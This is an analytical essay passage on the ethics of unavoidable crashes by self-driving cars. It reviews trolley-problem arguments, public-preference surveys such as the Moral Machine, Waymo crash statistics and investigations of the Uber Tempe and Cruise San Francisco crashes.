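Other philosophers think that dilemmas distract from more important questions. Johannes Himmelreich's *Never Mind the Trolley* (2018) recommends studying the ethics of mundane driving situations instead. He argues, according to Nyholm's *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem* (2023), that a car going too fast to avoid a crash is probably also going too fast to make a meaningful choice. He also considers the question political, because people will go on disagreeing about how cars should handle risk, and a democratic society needs a procedure for settling that disagreement rather than an answer from a philosopher.

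Another objection is that trolley cases make it seem as if engineers write explicit rules for the software, when many systems learn from examples. Lundgren (2020), in *Safety requirements vs. crashing ethically*, builds on Himmelreich's point and argues that verdicts on choices between two options are of little use for either method. The verdicts are too few and too simple to train a system, and nobody has shown how to turn them into general rules.

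Lundgren would settle the safety requirements for self-driving cars before the ethics of crashes. Crash ethics matters only in the small share of accidents that involve a real choice, and only if society allows the cars at all. Whether to allow them depends on how safe they are, which is hard to establish. Lundgren cites an estimate that developers would need 11 billion miles of driving to show that self-driving cars cause 20% fewer deaths per mile than human drivers.

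Human error causes about 93% of crashes in the United States. About a third of those errors involve intoxication, 30% speeding and 20% distraction. Alcohol locks, speed limiters and attention monitors could prevent many of them, so Lundgren argues that regulators should compare self-driving cars with human-driven cars that have this equipment, not with today's accident figures.

Lundgren also points out, against the engineers, that a crash can happen without anybody having made a mistake earlier, because safety policy sometimes allows more crashes so that fewer are serious. Roundabouts have more accidents than four-way crossings, but most are minor, while accidents at crossings are often severe. Designers who tried to eliminate every crash would choose the crossing, and more people would be badly hurt.

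These are good reasons to work on safety requirements first, but they don't justify putting off crash rules indefinitely. Companies already operate self-driving cars on public roads, and any car a regulator approves could face an unavoidable crash.

### What unrealistic cases are good for

Philosopher Geoff Keeling's *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles* defends the comparison without claiming that trolley cases are realistic. Nyholm reports that Keeling likens these cases to the ideal gas law, which describes no actual gas exactly but helps physicists understand real ones. Similarly, a case whose outcomes are certain can help people work out which values should guide a car.

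Lundgren replies that the hard part is applying conclusions from idealized cases to real ones. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson has argued that people have a right not to be exposed to risk, which others may override only under certain conditions. If so, a designer can't work out when it is acceptable to impose a one in a million chance of death on somebody who gets nothing in return just by knowing which of two certain deaths is worse. Philosophers have no agreed way to correct such judgments for risk, unlike physicists, who know how to correct the ideal gas law for real gases.

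Keeling's defence works better for testing rules than for deriving them, and even Goodall agrees on this point. He considers a car that must hit one of two motorcyclists, only one of whom wears a helmet. Under a rule to maximise safety, the car would always hit the rider with the helmet, who is more likely to survive. Many people would find this unfair because it penalises the rider who took precautions. Even if this case never occurs, it exposes a defect in a rule that sounds unobjectionable.

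The same case exposes a gap in the German rules. Rule 9 prohibits distinctions by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution, but wearing a helmet is none of these. A programmer could argue that the general permission to reduce injuries allows the car to aim for the person wearing one. Engineers test brakes in conditions that drivers rarely meet, and rules should be tested against rare cases too.

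In 2016, Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids published one of the main criticisms of the comparison, arguing that trolley cases leave out risk and set aside moral and legal responsibility, which no one can ignore after a real crash. In 2023, Nyholm still accepted those differences but considered the comparison instructive, because finding the differences is a good way to learn what matters on the road.

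One such difference supports the engineers' habit of asking how a situation arose. In the usual trolley cases, everyone in danger is equally innocent, but the philosophers Antti Kauppinen and Frances Kamm both point out that this is often false in traffic. If a reckless driver forces a car to choose between hitting that driver and hitting a careful cyclist, many people would think it fair for the driver to bear more of the risk. The cause of the situation then matters to the car's choice, as well as to preventing similar situations. However, a car could rarely establish fault in half a second, and if it guessed, it would be punishing people without a trial.

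### A car without a rule

A company can refuse to discuss dilemmas, but in an unavoidable crash its cars will still brake, swerve or hold their course, depending on their ordinary planning software. In 2016 Christoph von Hugo, a Mercedes representative, told an interviewer that Mercedes's self-driving cars would put their occupants first. Nyholm recounts that after a public outcry, von Hugo said his remarks had been taken out of context and that the company had not decided the matter.

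The same applies to a system that learns from examples. If engineers train it on recordings of human drivers, it may swerve because frightened people swerve. If they reward it for avoiding collisions of any kind, it may treat hitting a lamp post as being as bad as hitting a pedestrian. Although nobody would have chosen to endanger the pedestrian, the engineers chose the training data and the reward, and could have tested what the car does as a result.

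This matters in practice because a large fleet would face many forced choices. The earlier fault tree calculation, which used invented figures, gave 4×10⁻⁷ forced choices per hour for a car driving at 30 km/h. At that rate, three million robotaxis driving a combined 7.5 billion hours a year would face 3,000 forced choices annually. A software default would affect all of them in the same way, whereas a human driver's reflexes affect only one crash.

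Kirchmair concludes that leaving the matter unregulated also needs a justification, because it may let people die whom a better rule would have saved. That is right, but a default can be justified. A manufacturer can defend straight-line braking if it examined the alternatives and chose braking for Davnall's reasons, but not if it never looked at the alternatives, even if the cars behave identically.

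### How prevention distributes risk

Prevention also involves moral choices, because many preventive measures help some people at the expense of others. Goodall discusses a Google patent in which a self-driving car in the middle lane has a large truck on its left and a small car on its right. To maximise overall safety, it moves away from the truck and closer to the small car.

Suppose a self-driving car in the centre of its lane would hit the truck 10 times and the small car 10 times in a billion such passes. Suppose also that a collision with the truck does five times as much harm as one with the small car. The total is 10 × 5 + 10 × 1, or 60 units of harm. If moving over cuts the truck collisions to 6 and raises the small-car collisions to 14, the total falls to 44, about a quarter less, but people in small cars have 40% more collisions. Much of the benefit goes to the self-driving car's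 own passengers, who would suffer more than the truck's occupants in a collision.

Goodall examines such cases with a list of questions from Hansson, including whether the people exposed to a risk also benefit from it, had any say in it, and know about it. The answer to all three is probably no for the people in the small car. Following distance raises a similar problem. A car might leave a longer gap behind heavy vehicles because hitting one would be worse. It would then follow small, cheap cars more closely and hit them more often, and the owners of those cars may be poorer on average.

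Even a simple lane change requires someone to put values on different kinds of harm. In another Google patent that Goodall describes, a car is stuck behind a truck that blocks its view of a traffic light, and must decide whether to move left to see better. The patent gives example values for what could go wrong, including 100,000 for hitting a pedestrian, 20,000 for being hit by an oncoming vehicle and 50 for interfering with a planned right turn. Hitting a pedestrian therefore counts as 2,000 times worse than interfering with the turn. A working system of this type needs real values in place of these examples.

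Speed limits involve the same kind of exchange. Goodall cites official American figures from 2015 that value preventing a death at $9.4 million and an hour of a traveller's time at $13.30. Preventing one death is therefore worth about 707,000 hours of travel time. In the earlier example with invented figures, slowing to 30 km/h on busy streets added about 5,700 hours of travel time for each forced choice avoided, worth about $76,000 with one person in each car. At the official values, the slower speed is worthwhile if at least one in 124 of those forced choices would have killed somebody. On quiet streets, the delay was more than 700,000 hours for each forced choice avoided, so slowing down would not be worthwhile on these grounds alone even if nearly every one would have been fatal.

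Goodall warns against using official dollar values of a life once a particular person is almost certain to die. Paying the official figure of $9.4 million doesn't entitle anyone to kill somebody, and rescuers don't consult it before digging for trapped miners. A value that helps to set a speed limit can therefore be the wrong one for deciding what to do in a crash, so designers can't assume that a rule for prevention will also work for forced choices.

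Prevention removes some of the moral question, because better brakes and earlier detection make almost everyone safer and cost mainly money. It also moves much of the rest to an earlier stage. When a measure shifts risk from one group to another, the shifts are usually small, no one knows in advance who will be hurt, and there is time to debate the rule, measure its effects and change it. Those are much better conditions for a fair decision than the last half second before a crash, though some of the question still has to be settled then.

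### Ventilators in 2020

The novelist Dorothy Allison objected to trolley-style cases for the same reason as the engineers. When asked whether to send the only lifeboat to five people or to one, she refused to answer and said the proper question was why nobody had provided more lifeboats. Nyholm reports that the philosopher Allen Wood found this reaction far more sensible than what most philosophers write about such cases.

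The Covid-19 pandemic tested this view. In the spring of 2020, some hospitals had more patients who needed intensive care than they could treat, and others prepared to run out of ventilators, the machines that help patients breathe. Allison's question was a good one, because governments could have kept larger stocks, ordered machines sooner or slowed the spread of the virus earlier. But a doctor with one free ventilator and two patients could do none of these things and needed a way to choose. Even "first come, first served" is a rule, and it favours people who fell ill earlier or live closer to the hospital.

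An example with invented numbers shows how prevention and allocation fit together. Ten patients each need a ventilator to survive. On a ventilator, five of them have an 80% chance of survival and the other five have a 40% chance.

| Ventilators | Expected survivors if the best chances come first | Expected survivors with a lottery |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4.4 | 3.6 |
| 9 | 5.6 | 5.4 |
| 10 | 6.0 | 6.0 |

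Adding three machines saves more lives than changing the rule. It also makes the choice of rule matter less, because the gap between the two methods shrinks from 0.8 lives to 0.2. But the hospital still needs a rule until it has the tenth machine, and the table doesn't show which rule is right. A lottery saves fewer people, but it gives the sickest patients the same chance as everyone else.

Writing an allocation rule also takes little effort away from prevention, because the doctors and ethicists who draft hospital guidance are not the people who order ventilators. A rule may even help prevention, since a document that sets out who will go without treatment is a strong argument for buying more machines.

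A simpler rule suits cars better than hospitals. Doctors usually have time to examine their patients and can reconsider as their condition changes, but a car has a fraction of a second to act and can't tell who is frail. Davnall thinks it is regrettable but sometimes necessary for doctors to consider age when there are too few organs for transplant, and argues that a car should avoid doing so because it can decide how to act without knowing anybody's age.

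### The four claims after the arguments

Nobody can show by argument alone that forced choices are rare. Goodall's point about uncertainty rules out only the philosophers' simplest cases, in which the outcome of each option is certain. Researchers need crash records to find out how often cars end up with only dangerous options.

Investigators also cannot show by argument that most forced choices had causes somebody could have removed. They have to establish that from real crashes, and check that removing the cause would not have led to worse accidents elsewhere, as replacing a roundabout with a crossing might.

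The claim that effort is better spent on prevention is fairly well supported. Lundgren's reasoning supports it for regulators and manufacturers, because safety requirements affect every journey and determine whether the cars should be on the road. The ventilator example also supports it, although prevention and dealing with the cases it misses are often different people's jobs.

Cars still need a rule for the remaining cases, because a car will do something in every forced choice, and its makers can find out what and change it. The rule for a single vehicle can be short. The car should brake hard in its lane, ignore personal characteristics, and not steer towards anyone outside its path. This rule is easy to test and needs little from the sensors, but it can leave more people in danger. If a truck crosses the centre line, for example, the car must stay off a pavement with one pedestrian on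 it, even if the car is carrying five passengers. Germany's rule 9 supports that answer, but a rule to minimise deaths would not.

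## What forced-choice surveys measure

A company or regulator that adopts a rule for unavoidable crashes needs the public to accept it. A car that brakes in its lane and ignores personal characteristics, for example, would sometimes kill a child when swerving would have killed an elderly person. To find out which rules people would accept, psychologists have described such crashes and asked whom the car should spare.

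### The Moral Machine

The largest of these surveys is the Moral Machine, a website that opened in June 2016. In *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) analysed 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. They reported that more than 2.3 million people took part.

Each scenario shows a self-driving car that will kill one group if it stays on course and another if it swerves. Users click on the outcome they prefer. Each group has one to five characters, drawn from 20 types that include a pregnant woman, a doctor, a criminal and a dog. Users answer 13 scenarios at a time, one of which is completely random. The other 12 are split evenly among six contrasts: men and women, young and old, fit and unfit, high and low status, humans and pets, and more and fewer characters. The software also randomly varies which group dies if the car stays on course, whether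 one group is inside the car, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally.

This design allows about 26 million scenarios, too many to analyse one by one, so Awad and colleagues used conjoint analysis, which estimates the effect of each feature by averaging over all the others. The effect of age, defined as the probability of sparing young characters minus the probability of sparing old ones, was 0.49. Sparing one group means killing the other, so the two probabilities add to 1. Users therefore spared the young in about 75% of these choices and the old in about 25%.

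The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Users also favoured women, fit people and people of high status, but less strongly. Preferences varied by region. In a group of mostly Asian and Islamic countries, for example, the preference for the young was much weaker than elsewhere.

The users chose to visit the site, so they aren't a representative sample of their countries. Age, gender, education, income, politics and religion made little difference among the 492,921 users who answered questions about themselves, and never reversed a preference. That is somewhat reassuring, but people who enjoy such a game may differ from others in ways the questions didn't cover. Awad and colleagues advise policymakers not to treat the data as conclusive.

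### Two certain outcomes

Keeling defines trolley cases for cars by four features, as Rodríguez-Alcázar, Bermejo-Luque and Molina-Pérez report in *Do Automated Vehicles Face Moral Dilemmas?*. The car must choose one of two actions, it knows what each will cause, each action benefits some people and burdens others, and no action can satisfy everyone. The Moral Machine's scenarios have all four features. In them, the car always recognises each character correctly, and the victims always die. Awad and colleagues call these assumptions technologically unrealistic but necessary to keep the project manageable.

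Users can't make the car brake or make it slow down earlier. Someone who thinks the car should never have been going so fast must still pick a victim or leave the site.

The average also doesn't show how many people hold each view. Suppose 49% of users always spare the young and 51% ignore age. The second group decides by other features, which vary at random, so it spares the young half the time. Together, the two groups spare the young in 0.49 + 0.51 × 0.5 = 74.5% of choices, the same as the Moral Machine's result. So that result is compatible with a small majority wanting cars to ignore age.

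### An option to treat people equally

In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) tested how the available options affect people's answers by randomly assigning 2,352 people in the United States and Britain to two versions of a survey. One version made participants choose which group a car should kill to save the other. The second added the option of treating both groups equally. When people had to choose between men and women, 87.7% saved the women. When they could also choose to treat men and women equally, 97.9% did. In another study, with 993 Americans, 89.9% preferred a car that considers only the situation, such as the number of people in danger, to one that also considers who they are.

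In *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020), the Moral Machine team objected to Bigman and Gray's wording because the first two options contained the word "kill" and the third did not. They argued that an equally accurate third option would be that the car should "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people", which sounds much less attractive. Bigman and Gray had also tried a more neutral version with 843 Americans, in which the car decides whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. On half the questions, the share choosing equality was 16 to 27 percentage points lower than with the original wording.

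The team also published answers from 585,531 Moral Machine users who had set a slider for each preference after finishing their scenarios. The midpoint, which meant equal treatment, was the most common answer for gender, fitness and social status, but not for age or for whether pedestrians were crossing legally. The slider answers clearly contradicted the scenario results only for status, where the same users had favoured high-status characters. They are weaker evidence on age than they appear, because each slider started at an estimate based on the user's earlier choices. Users who had spared children in the forced-choice scenarios therefore had to move the slider to express a preference for equality.

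"Treat them equally" also doesn't determine what a car should do. Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025) point out in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles* that ignoring personal characteristics only rules out some reasons for a decision. The car still needs a rule, such as staying on course, choosing at random or alternating between the two kinds of victim. They offered 102 people one of these rules at a time as the third option. When offered each rule, participants chose staying on course 76% of the time, random choice 67% and alternation 61%.

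The three wordings give very different results for age:

| Third option | Chose it for gender | Chose it for age |
|---|---|---|
| Treat both groups equally (Bigman and Gray) | 97.9% | 77.3% |
| Decide without considering personal features (Bigman and Gray) | 92.6% | 61.1% |
| Follow a specific impartial rule (Paulo and colleagues) | 89.5% | 41.2% |

The samples differ, and the last figure for age could be off by nine or ten points because it comes from only 102 people. Even so, a large majority rejected distinctions by gender under every wording, while the majority view on age varied with the wording. Germany's ban on distinguishing by age or gender therefore appears to have firm public support for gender but not for age.

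### Uncertain outcomes and emergency braking

In *How Should Autonomous Cars Drive?* (2019), Meder, Fleischhut and colleagues made the outcomes uncertain. In their first experiment, a pedestrian suddenly appears in front of a car. The car can make an emergency stop in its lane and perhaps hit the pedestrian, or swerve while stopping and perhaps hit a bystander on the pavement. According to *To crash or swerve?* (2018), a press release from the Society for Risk Analysis, the 872 participants learned that the chance of hitting the pedestrian was 20%, 50% or 80%, and that the chance of hitting the bystander was either 50% or unknown.

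More than 85% of participants wanted the car to stay in its lane, and about 70% did when the risk to the bystander was unknown. When staying carried a 20% risk and swerving a 50% risk, nobody chose to swerve. When both risks were 50%, participants still found staying more acceptable. Meder and colleagues conclude that people see an emergency stop in the lane as a reasonable default, even when it does not minimise the expected harm.

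In the second experiment, 766 people judged the car after learning what had happened. About 40% thought swerving was the right choice if the car had swerved without hitting anyone, but fewer than 20% did if it had hit somebody. When the car had stayed in its lane, the outcome made no difference to what people thought it should have done.

These results support the rule of braking in a straight line better than the Moral Machine results do, because participants chose among options closer to those a real car has. They also suggest that the public would still accept the rule after a death. But the story starts when the pedestrian appears, so participants could not say that the car should have been going slower.

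### Answers on paper and real choices

Relying on surveys also means assuming that answers about imaginary victims indicate how people respond to real ones. Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, tested this assumption with live mice. Participants first answered ordinary trolley questions about sacrificing one person to save five. Some then had to decide whether to give one mouse an electric shock or let five other mice receive it. The shock was fake, but they didn't know that. Others only imagined the same situation.

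*Of Mice, and Men, and Trolleys* (2018), a conference abstract by Roets, Bostyn and Sevenhant, reports an experiment with 208 participants. Answers to trolley dilemmas did not predict what people did when faced with real mice, although they did predict some of what people felt and thought about the decision. Participants who only imagined the mice were twice as likely to refuse to shock the single mouse as those who faced real ones.

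Colman, Gold and Pulford note in their commentary, *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems*, that earlier studies had already compared imaginary and real dilemmas, and that this study changed the victims to mice and the harm to a shock. The failed prediction may therefore reflect the difference between people and mice as much as the difference between imagining and acting. The higher refusal rate is stronger evidence that imagining and acting differ, because both groups faced the same choice about mice.

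Moral Machine users judge what a car should do, not what they would do at the wheel, so the mouse experiment does not directly contradict the survey. The experiment matters more for predictions about public reactions. Awad and colleagues expect a strong backlash the day a self-driving car sacrifices children, but answers to a game are weak evidence of how people would react to a real death.

### The case for common-sense tests

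In *Doubting Driverless Dilemmas* (2020), the psychologist Julian De Freitas and colleagues argued that the dilemmas are too contrived to be of practical use, and that neither engineers nor policymakers should rely on them for decisions about safety. In a 2021 article, De Freitas and colleagues proposed practical common-sense tests instead. Examiners presume that a person who passes a driving test has the common sense to handle new situations, but there is not yet reason to presume this of a self-driving car. A common-sense test could check, for instance, whether a car slows down beside a row of parked vans, which no Moral Machine scenario can do.

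According to Paulo and colleagues, De Freitas and the psychologist Mina Cikara also found that participants were outraged by cars programmed to kill members of a particular group, even a group they did not favour. Cars that chose at random provoked less outrage. This suggests that people can have a preference and still not want a manufacturer to build it into a car.

The original Moral Machine paper already responds to much of this criticism. Awad and colleagues wrote that public preferences should not necessarily be the main basis for policy. They set out to measure public values, not to write a specification for a car. They considered those values important because people may refuse to buy or tolerate cars whose rules they find repugnant. They also argued that society needs to agree on a rule, however rare the dilemmas are.

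This defence is sound, but it doesn't cover Awad and colleagues' further suggestion that the three strongest preferences they found could be "essential building blocks for machine ethics". That suggestion is too strong for the preference for sparing the young, which depends heavily on how the question is worded.

De Freitas's proposal is more useful for preventing crashes, but it also depends on public values. A test beside the vans needs a pass mark, and setting one means trading delay against safety. Rodríguez-Alcázar and colleagues consider such trade-offs political because they concern what a community should do, rather than one driver. Surveys can inform the community's decision, but adding up individual answers doesn't settle it.

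### A driving policy trained on collision judgements

In *The Ethical Decision Head*, Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026) went beyond measuring preferences and trained software on them. The software is meant to take over when braking can't prevent a crash, and it can then stay on course, swerve left or swerve right. The researchers wrote 200 scenarios with an imminent collision and described each to the software as a list of 40 numbers.

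Two people from a college population compared pairs of manoeuvres and picked the more ethical one in each pair. A model turned their choices into scores. If manoeuvres A and B have scores R_A and R_B, the model's probability that a rater prefers A is 1/(1 + e^(−(R_A − R_B))). Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives 73%. The software then learned to choose manoeuvres with a high total reward, in which these scores counted for 70% and fixed safety rules for 30%.

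Mbrice and colleagues compared the software's choices with a written rule to minimise pedestrian casualties. When trained on human ratings, the software followed the rule in 42.5% of test scenarios. Without the ratings, its accuracy peaked at 90.3%. They concluded that the raters had rated self-sacrifice above minimising casualties, and that the software had accurately learned this preference.

The evidence for that conclusion is weak. Mbrice and colleagues acknowledge that two raters can't represent people in general. The software also never swerved left, although the rule required it to in 100 of the 200 scenarios. A program that always swerved left would have scored 50% on the full set. A preference for self-sacrifice doesn't explain why the software would swerve right but never left, so at least part of the result probably comes from faulty training.

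A more basic problem is that raters can't choose braking. Braking can make a collision less severe even when it can't prevent one, as in the tunnel example. Software trained on these choices can't learn that braking is often the best response, even if its raters believe it is. The experiment does show that restricting the options, which merely simplifies a survey, limits what a machine can do once engineers train it on the answers.

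### Experts on overtaking a cyclist

Other researchers have left crashes out of their studies altogether. For *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 experts, 12 from universities and six from industry. They first asked open questions about what a self-driving car should consider when it plans a manoeuvre. The answers fell into 13 categories, including safety, fairness, obeying the law, efficiency and comfort.

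The experts then watched a video of a car behind a cyclist riding at half the car's speed. The passenger has an important meeting. Double yellow lines prohibit overtaking, but the opposite lane is empty. Only one expert, who was also the only one with a legal background, explicitly said that the car should stay behind the cyclist. Several said it should overtake despite the lines.

Experts on both sides appealed to safety. Staying behind the cyclist avoids a risky manoeuvre, but doing so for a long time can put pressure on the cyclist and disrupt the traffic behind. Engineers usually advise slowing down, but some of these experts thought that driving slowly here would create new risks. One added that a car allowed to take no risks would never move.

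The interviews are a good source of reasons that a designer might overlook, but 18 people can't show how common each view is. Suryana and colleagues recruited them through their own contacts and referrals, mostly in the Netherlands, the United States and Britain. The researchers began by asking what would happen next, so many answers were predictions rather than recommendations. Some experts assumed that the passenger could take the wheel, which doesn't help in designing a car without a driver.

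### What the answers leave open

All these studies measure people's preferences among a given set of options, but they can't show how often anyone faces those options. The Moral Machine software generates only forced choices, so its 40 million answers contain no more information about how often dilemmas occur than one answer would. Awad and colleagues consider that frequency extremely hard to estimate even for human drivers. Drivers who die can't report whether they had a choice, and survivors may not have realised that they had one.

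Answers to a forced-choice survey can't show whether somebody could have avoided the situation. A picture of a car with failed brakes doesn't include its maintenance record or its speed a few seconds earlier. The same limit applies to tests of AI agents when the test designers have removed the harmless options.

A survey could measure what people think of prevention by offering them a choice that comes before any dilemma arises. For example, it could ask whether they would accept a 20-minute trip instead of a 12-minute one if this made forced choices 15 times rarer. The answers would help designers decide how much delay to impose. But the factor of 15 comes from invented figures, and researchers would need real driving records to replace it.

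## What crash records and investigations show

Driverless cars have now driven enough miles for researchers to check the engineers' claims against crash totals and investigations of individual crashes.

### 271 million miles without a driver

Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, publishes the fullest record. By the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo compares the crashes on those miles with an estimate of how many human drivers would have had over the same distance. These are the main types of crash in which somebody was injured:

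| Type of crash | Human drivers (estimate) | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Front of one vehicle into the rear of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Following from an earlier crash | 55 | 23 | −59% |
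| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |

Across all crash types, Waymo had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers and 95% fewer crashes that seriously injured or killed someone. The published rates imply about three of these serious crashes for Waymo, against about 58 for human drivers. Because Waymo's count is so small, random variation alone means the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%.

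The human figures come from police records and traffic counts in the same counties. Waymo leaves out motorways and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It also adjusts the human injury rate upward, because the police never hear of about 32% of injury crashes. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be roughly 74%. Waymo makes no such correction for serious injuries, and it can't adjust for time of day. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed paper, applied the method to the first 56.7 million miles.

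The comparison is with all drivers, including drunk and tired ones. It therefore doesn't address Lundgren's proposal that regulators compare self-driving cars with human-driven cars that have alcohol locks and speed limiters. Waymo replies that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive, so nobody can calculate their crash rate.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, independently estimated crash rates for 2021 to 2024. Its researchers read the federal crash reports and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. These made up 22% of the 736 crashes on public roads with the automation switched on, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Waymo had 64 such crashes over about 50 million driverless miles, or 1.28 per million miles. The human rate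 was 4.06 per million miles, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

IIHS found that Waymo's cars had 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, almost the same as Waymo's own figure. Results varied more by city, with Waymo's rate for all reportable crashes 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco, and 4% higher in Austin, where Waymo had driven little. Other companies don't publish their driverless mileage, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates.

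### Looking for a choice between victims

These totals show that Waymo's cars seldom hurt people, but they don't show what options a car had when it did. To learn that, researchers have to read the short narratives in the crash reports that companies send NHTSA. Three of these reports, from the summer and autumn of 2026, describe crashes with serious injuries.

In Los Angeles, an SUV travelling at high speed crossed an intersection and three lanes of traffic and came at a Waymo head-on. The Waymo began to slow, and the impact pushed it back into a streetlight. The Machine Record's registry entry, *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*, reproduces the crash narrative. Davnall considered this kind of case hard. But the narrative leaves out whether the next lane was empty and whether anyone was standing on the pavement, so a reader can't tell whether the car faced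 a forced choice, had a clear way out, or couldn't have affected the outcome.

A crash in Miami Beach had more of the elements of a dilemma. A Waymo was slowly passing a pedestrian walking in the parking lane while a cyclist approached from the other direction. A parked car then pulled out, began a U-turn and hit the cyclist, whose bicycle slid into the front of the Waymo. The Machine Record's copy of the narrative shows that the Waymo had already stopped, so it never had to choose between the people on either side of it.

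The Machine Record's *A car that had struck a pedestrian on Venice Boulevard* reports that a car in Los Angeles hit a pedestrian, crossed the double yellow lines and struck a Waymo with two riders inside. Here too, the published summary doesn't describe what else the Waymo could have done.

None of the three narratives describes a choice between victims, but this is weak evidence that no such choice occurred. NHTSA's form covers injuries, airbags and vehicle movements, but has no field for the alternatives the software rejected. The company writes the narrative, and it has little reason to disclose that its software steered towards one person to spare another. A car that faced a forced choice might also hit nobody, by luck, and generate no report.

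Suppose nonetheless that no forced choice occurred in the 271.3 million miles. By the 3/N rule, the rate would then be below about one in 90 million miles, with 95% confidence. A fleet of three million robotaxis, each driving 50,000 miles a year, could still face up to 1,700 forced choices a year. If only one forced choice in ten could be recognised from a narrative, the limit would rise to one in 9 million miles, or nearly 17,000 a year for the fleet.

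A forced choice by definition ends in serious harm, so there can't have been more forced choices than crashes with serious injuries, however the crash narratives were written. There were about three such crashes. Even if all of them were forced choices, the long-run rate is below one in 35 million miles, or at most about 4,300 a year for the same fleet. Chatham's few million miles in 2016 could not rule out a rate more than 30 times as high.

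Even this limit may be too low. The options in a real dilemma carry a risk of harm rather than a certainty, so some dilemmas end with nobody badly hurt. Waymo also leaves a crash out of its serious category if it can't obtain the police report. The three crashes described above all happened after the June cut-off. If the police records confirm the injuries, the two in Los Angeles will add to a count that had reached only three in all the years before.

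In one investigation, NHTSA asked Waymo for video of the 30 seconds before each crash, along with the paths its software had planned and the movements it had predicted for other people, according to Waymo's reply to the agency. If regulators also asked for the paths the software had considered and rejected, they could count the moments when it found no harmless path.

### Tempe, March 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself at 45 mph with a human operator in the driver's seat. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents and recommends changes, set out the causes in NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Together with other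 accounts of its findings, the report gives this sequence:

- 5.6 seconds before impact, the system detected something ahead. It tracked Herzberg from then on but never identified her as a pedestrian. Its label kept changing, for example from vehicle to bicycle, and each change reset the tracking, so that it failed to see that she was moving into the car's path.
- At 1.5 seconds she was partly in the car's lane. According to *Blind Spot*, a short account of the crash, the system planned to steer around what it took to be a stationary object, then dropped the plan when it recognised that the object was moving.
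- At 1.2 seconds it recognised an emergency. Uber's engineers had programmed it to hold back braking for one second at this point, to prevent violent reactions to false alarms, as IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* explains.
- At about 1 second the operator, who had been looking down towards a mobile phone, looked up. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

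At 45 mph, a car with the half-second delay and good brakes from the earlier examples needs about 39 metres to stop, which it covers in two seconds at that speed. It would have stopped short of her if it had started to brake at any time in the first three and a half seconds after detecting her. Even if it had started to brake hard only 1.2 seconds before impact, it would have hit her at about 33 mph with the half-second delay, or about 20 mph without it.

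Only one person was in danger, so the car didn't face a choice between victims. For most of the 5.6 seconds, it could have spared her by slowing down. It didn't, partly because of a gap in the specification. Smart Cities Dive reported that the system wasn't programmed to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. In ISO 21448's terms, a person crossing there was a triggering condition.

The investigation and the press coverage point to many earlier changes that could have saved Herzberg or made the impact less severe:

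| Earlier change | Who could have made it |
|---|---|
| Predict the paths of people who cross away from a crosswalk | Uber's engineers |
| Leave the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking switched on, or fully replace them | Uber's engineers |
| Brake hard even when a crash is unavoidable | Uber's engineers |
| Keep two operators in each car and check that they watch the road | Uber's managers |
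| Watch the road | The operator |
| Require a plan for managing crash risk before allowing tests | Arizona and NHTSA |
| Lower the 45 mph limit, or provide a crossing where people already crossed | The road authorities |

Uber had cut the number of operators from two to one less than five months before the crash, according to Fortune (2019). The company told investigators that its revised software would have begun controlled braking more than four seconds before the impact. Streetsblog California's *Uber's Software Flaws Led to Fatal Crash* (2019) reports that the nearest crosswalk was 360 feet from a stretch of road that pedestrians had used before.

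The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight, Arizona's weak supervision and Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk as contributing factors. Green, in *Death By Uber 4*, objects to ranking the causes this way. The car had driven the same test route 72 times without incident, and Green argues that loss of vigilance was inevitable on such a task. If that is right, telling operators to pay attention would have been the least reliable of these changes, as Kletz's ranking of safeguards would predict. The NTSB's recommendations are consistent with this view, since it addressed them to NHTSA, Arizona, the association of state vehicle administrators and Uber, and none to operators.

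### San Francisco, October 2023

The Cruise crash in San Francisco comes closer to the philosophers' examples, because the robotaxi didn't cause the first collision. On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a woman who was crossing a street and threw her into the next lane, in front of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. The other driver fled. The Cruise car braked hard but hit her and stopped on top of her. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet, at up to about 7 mph. She survived with severe injuries.

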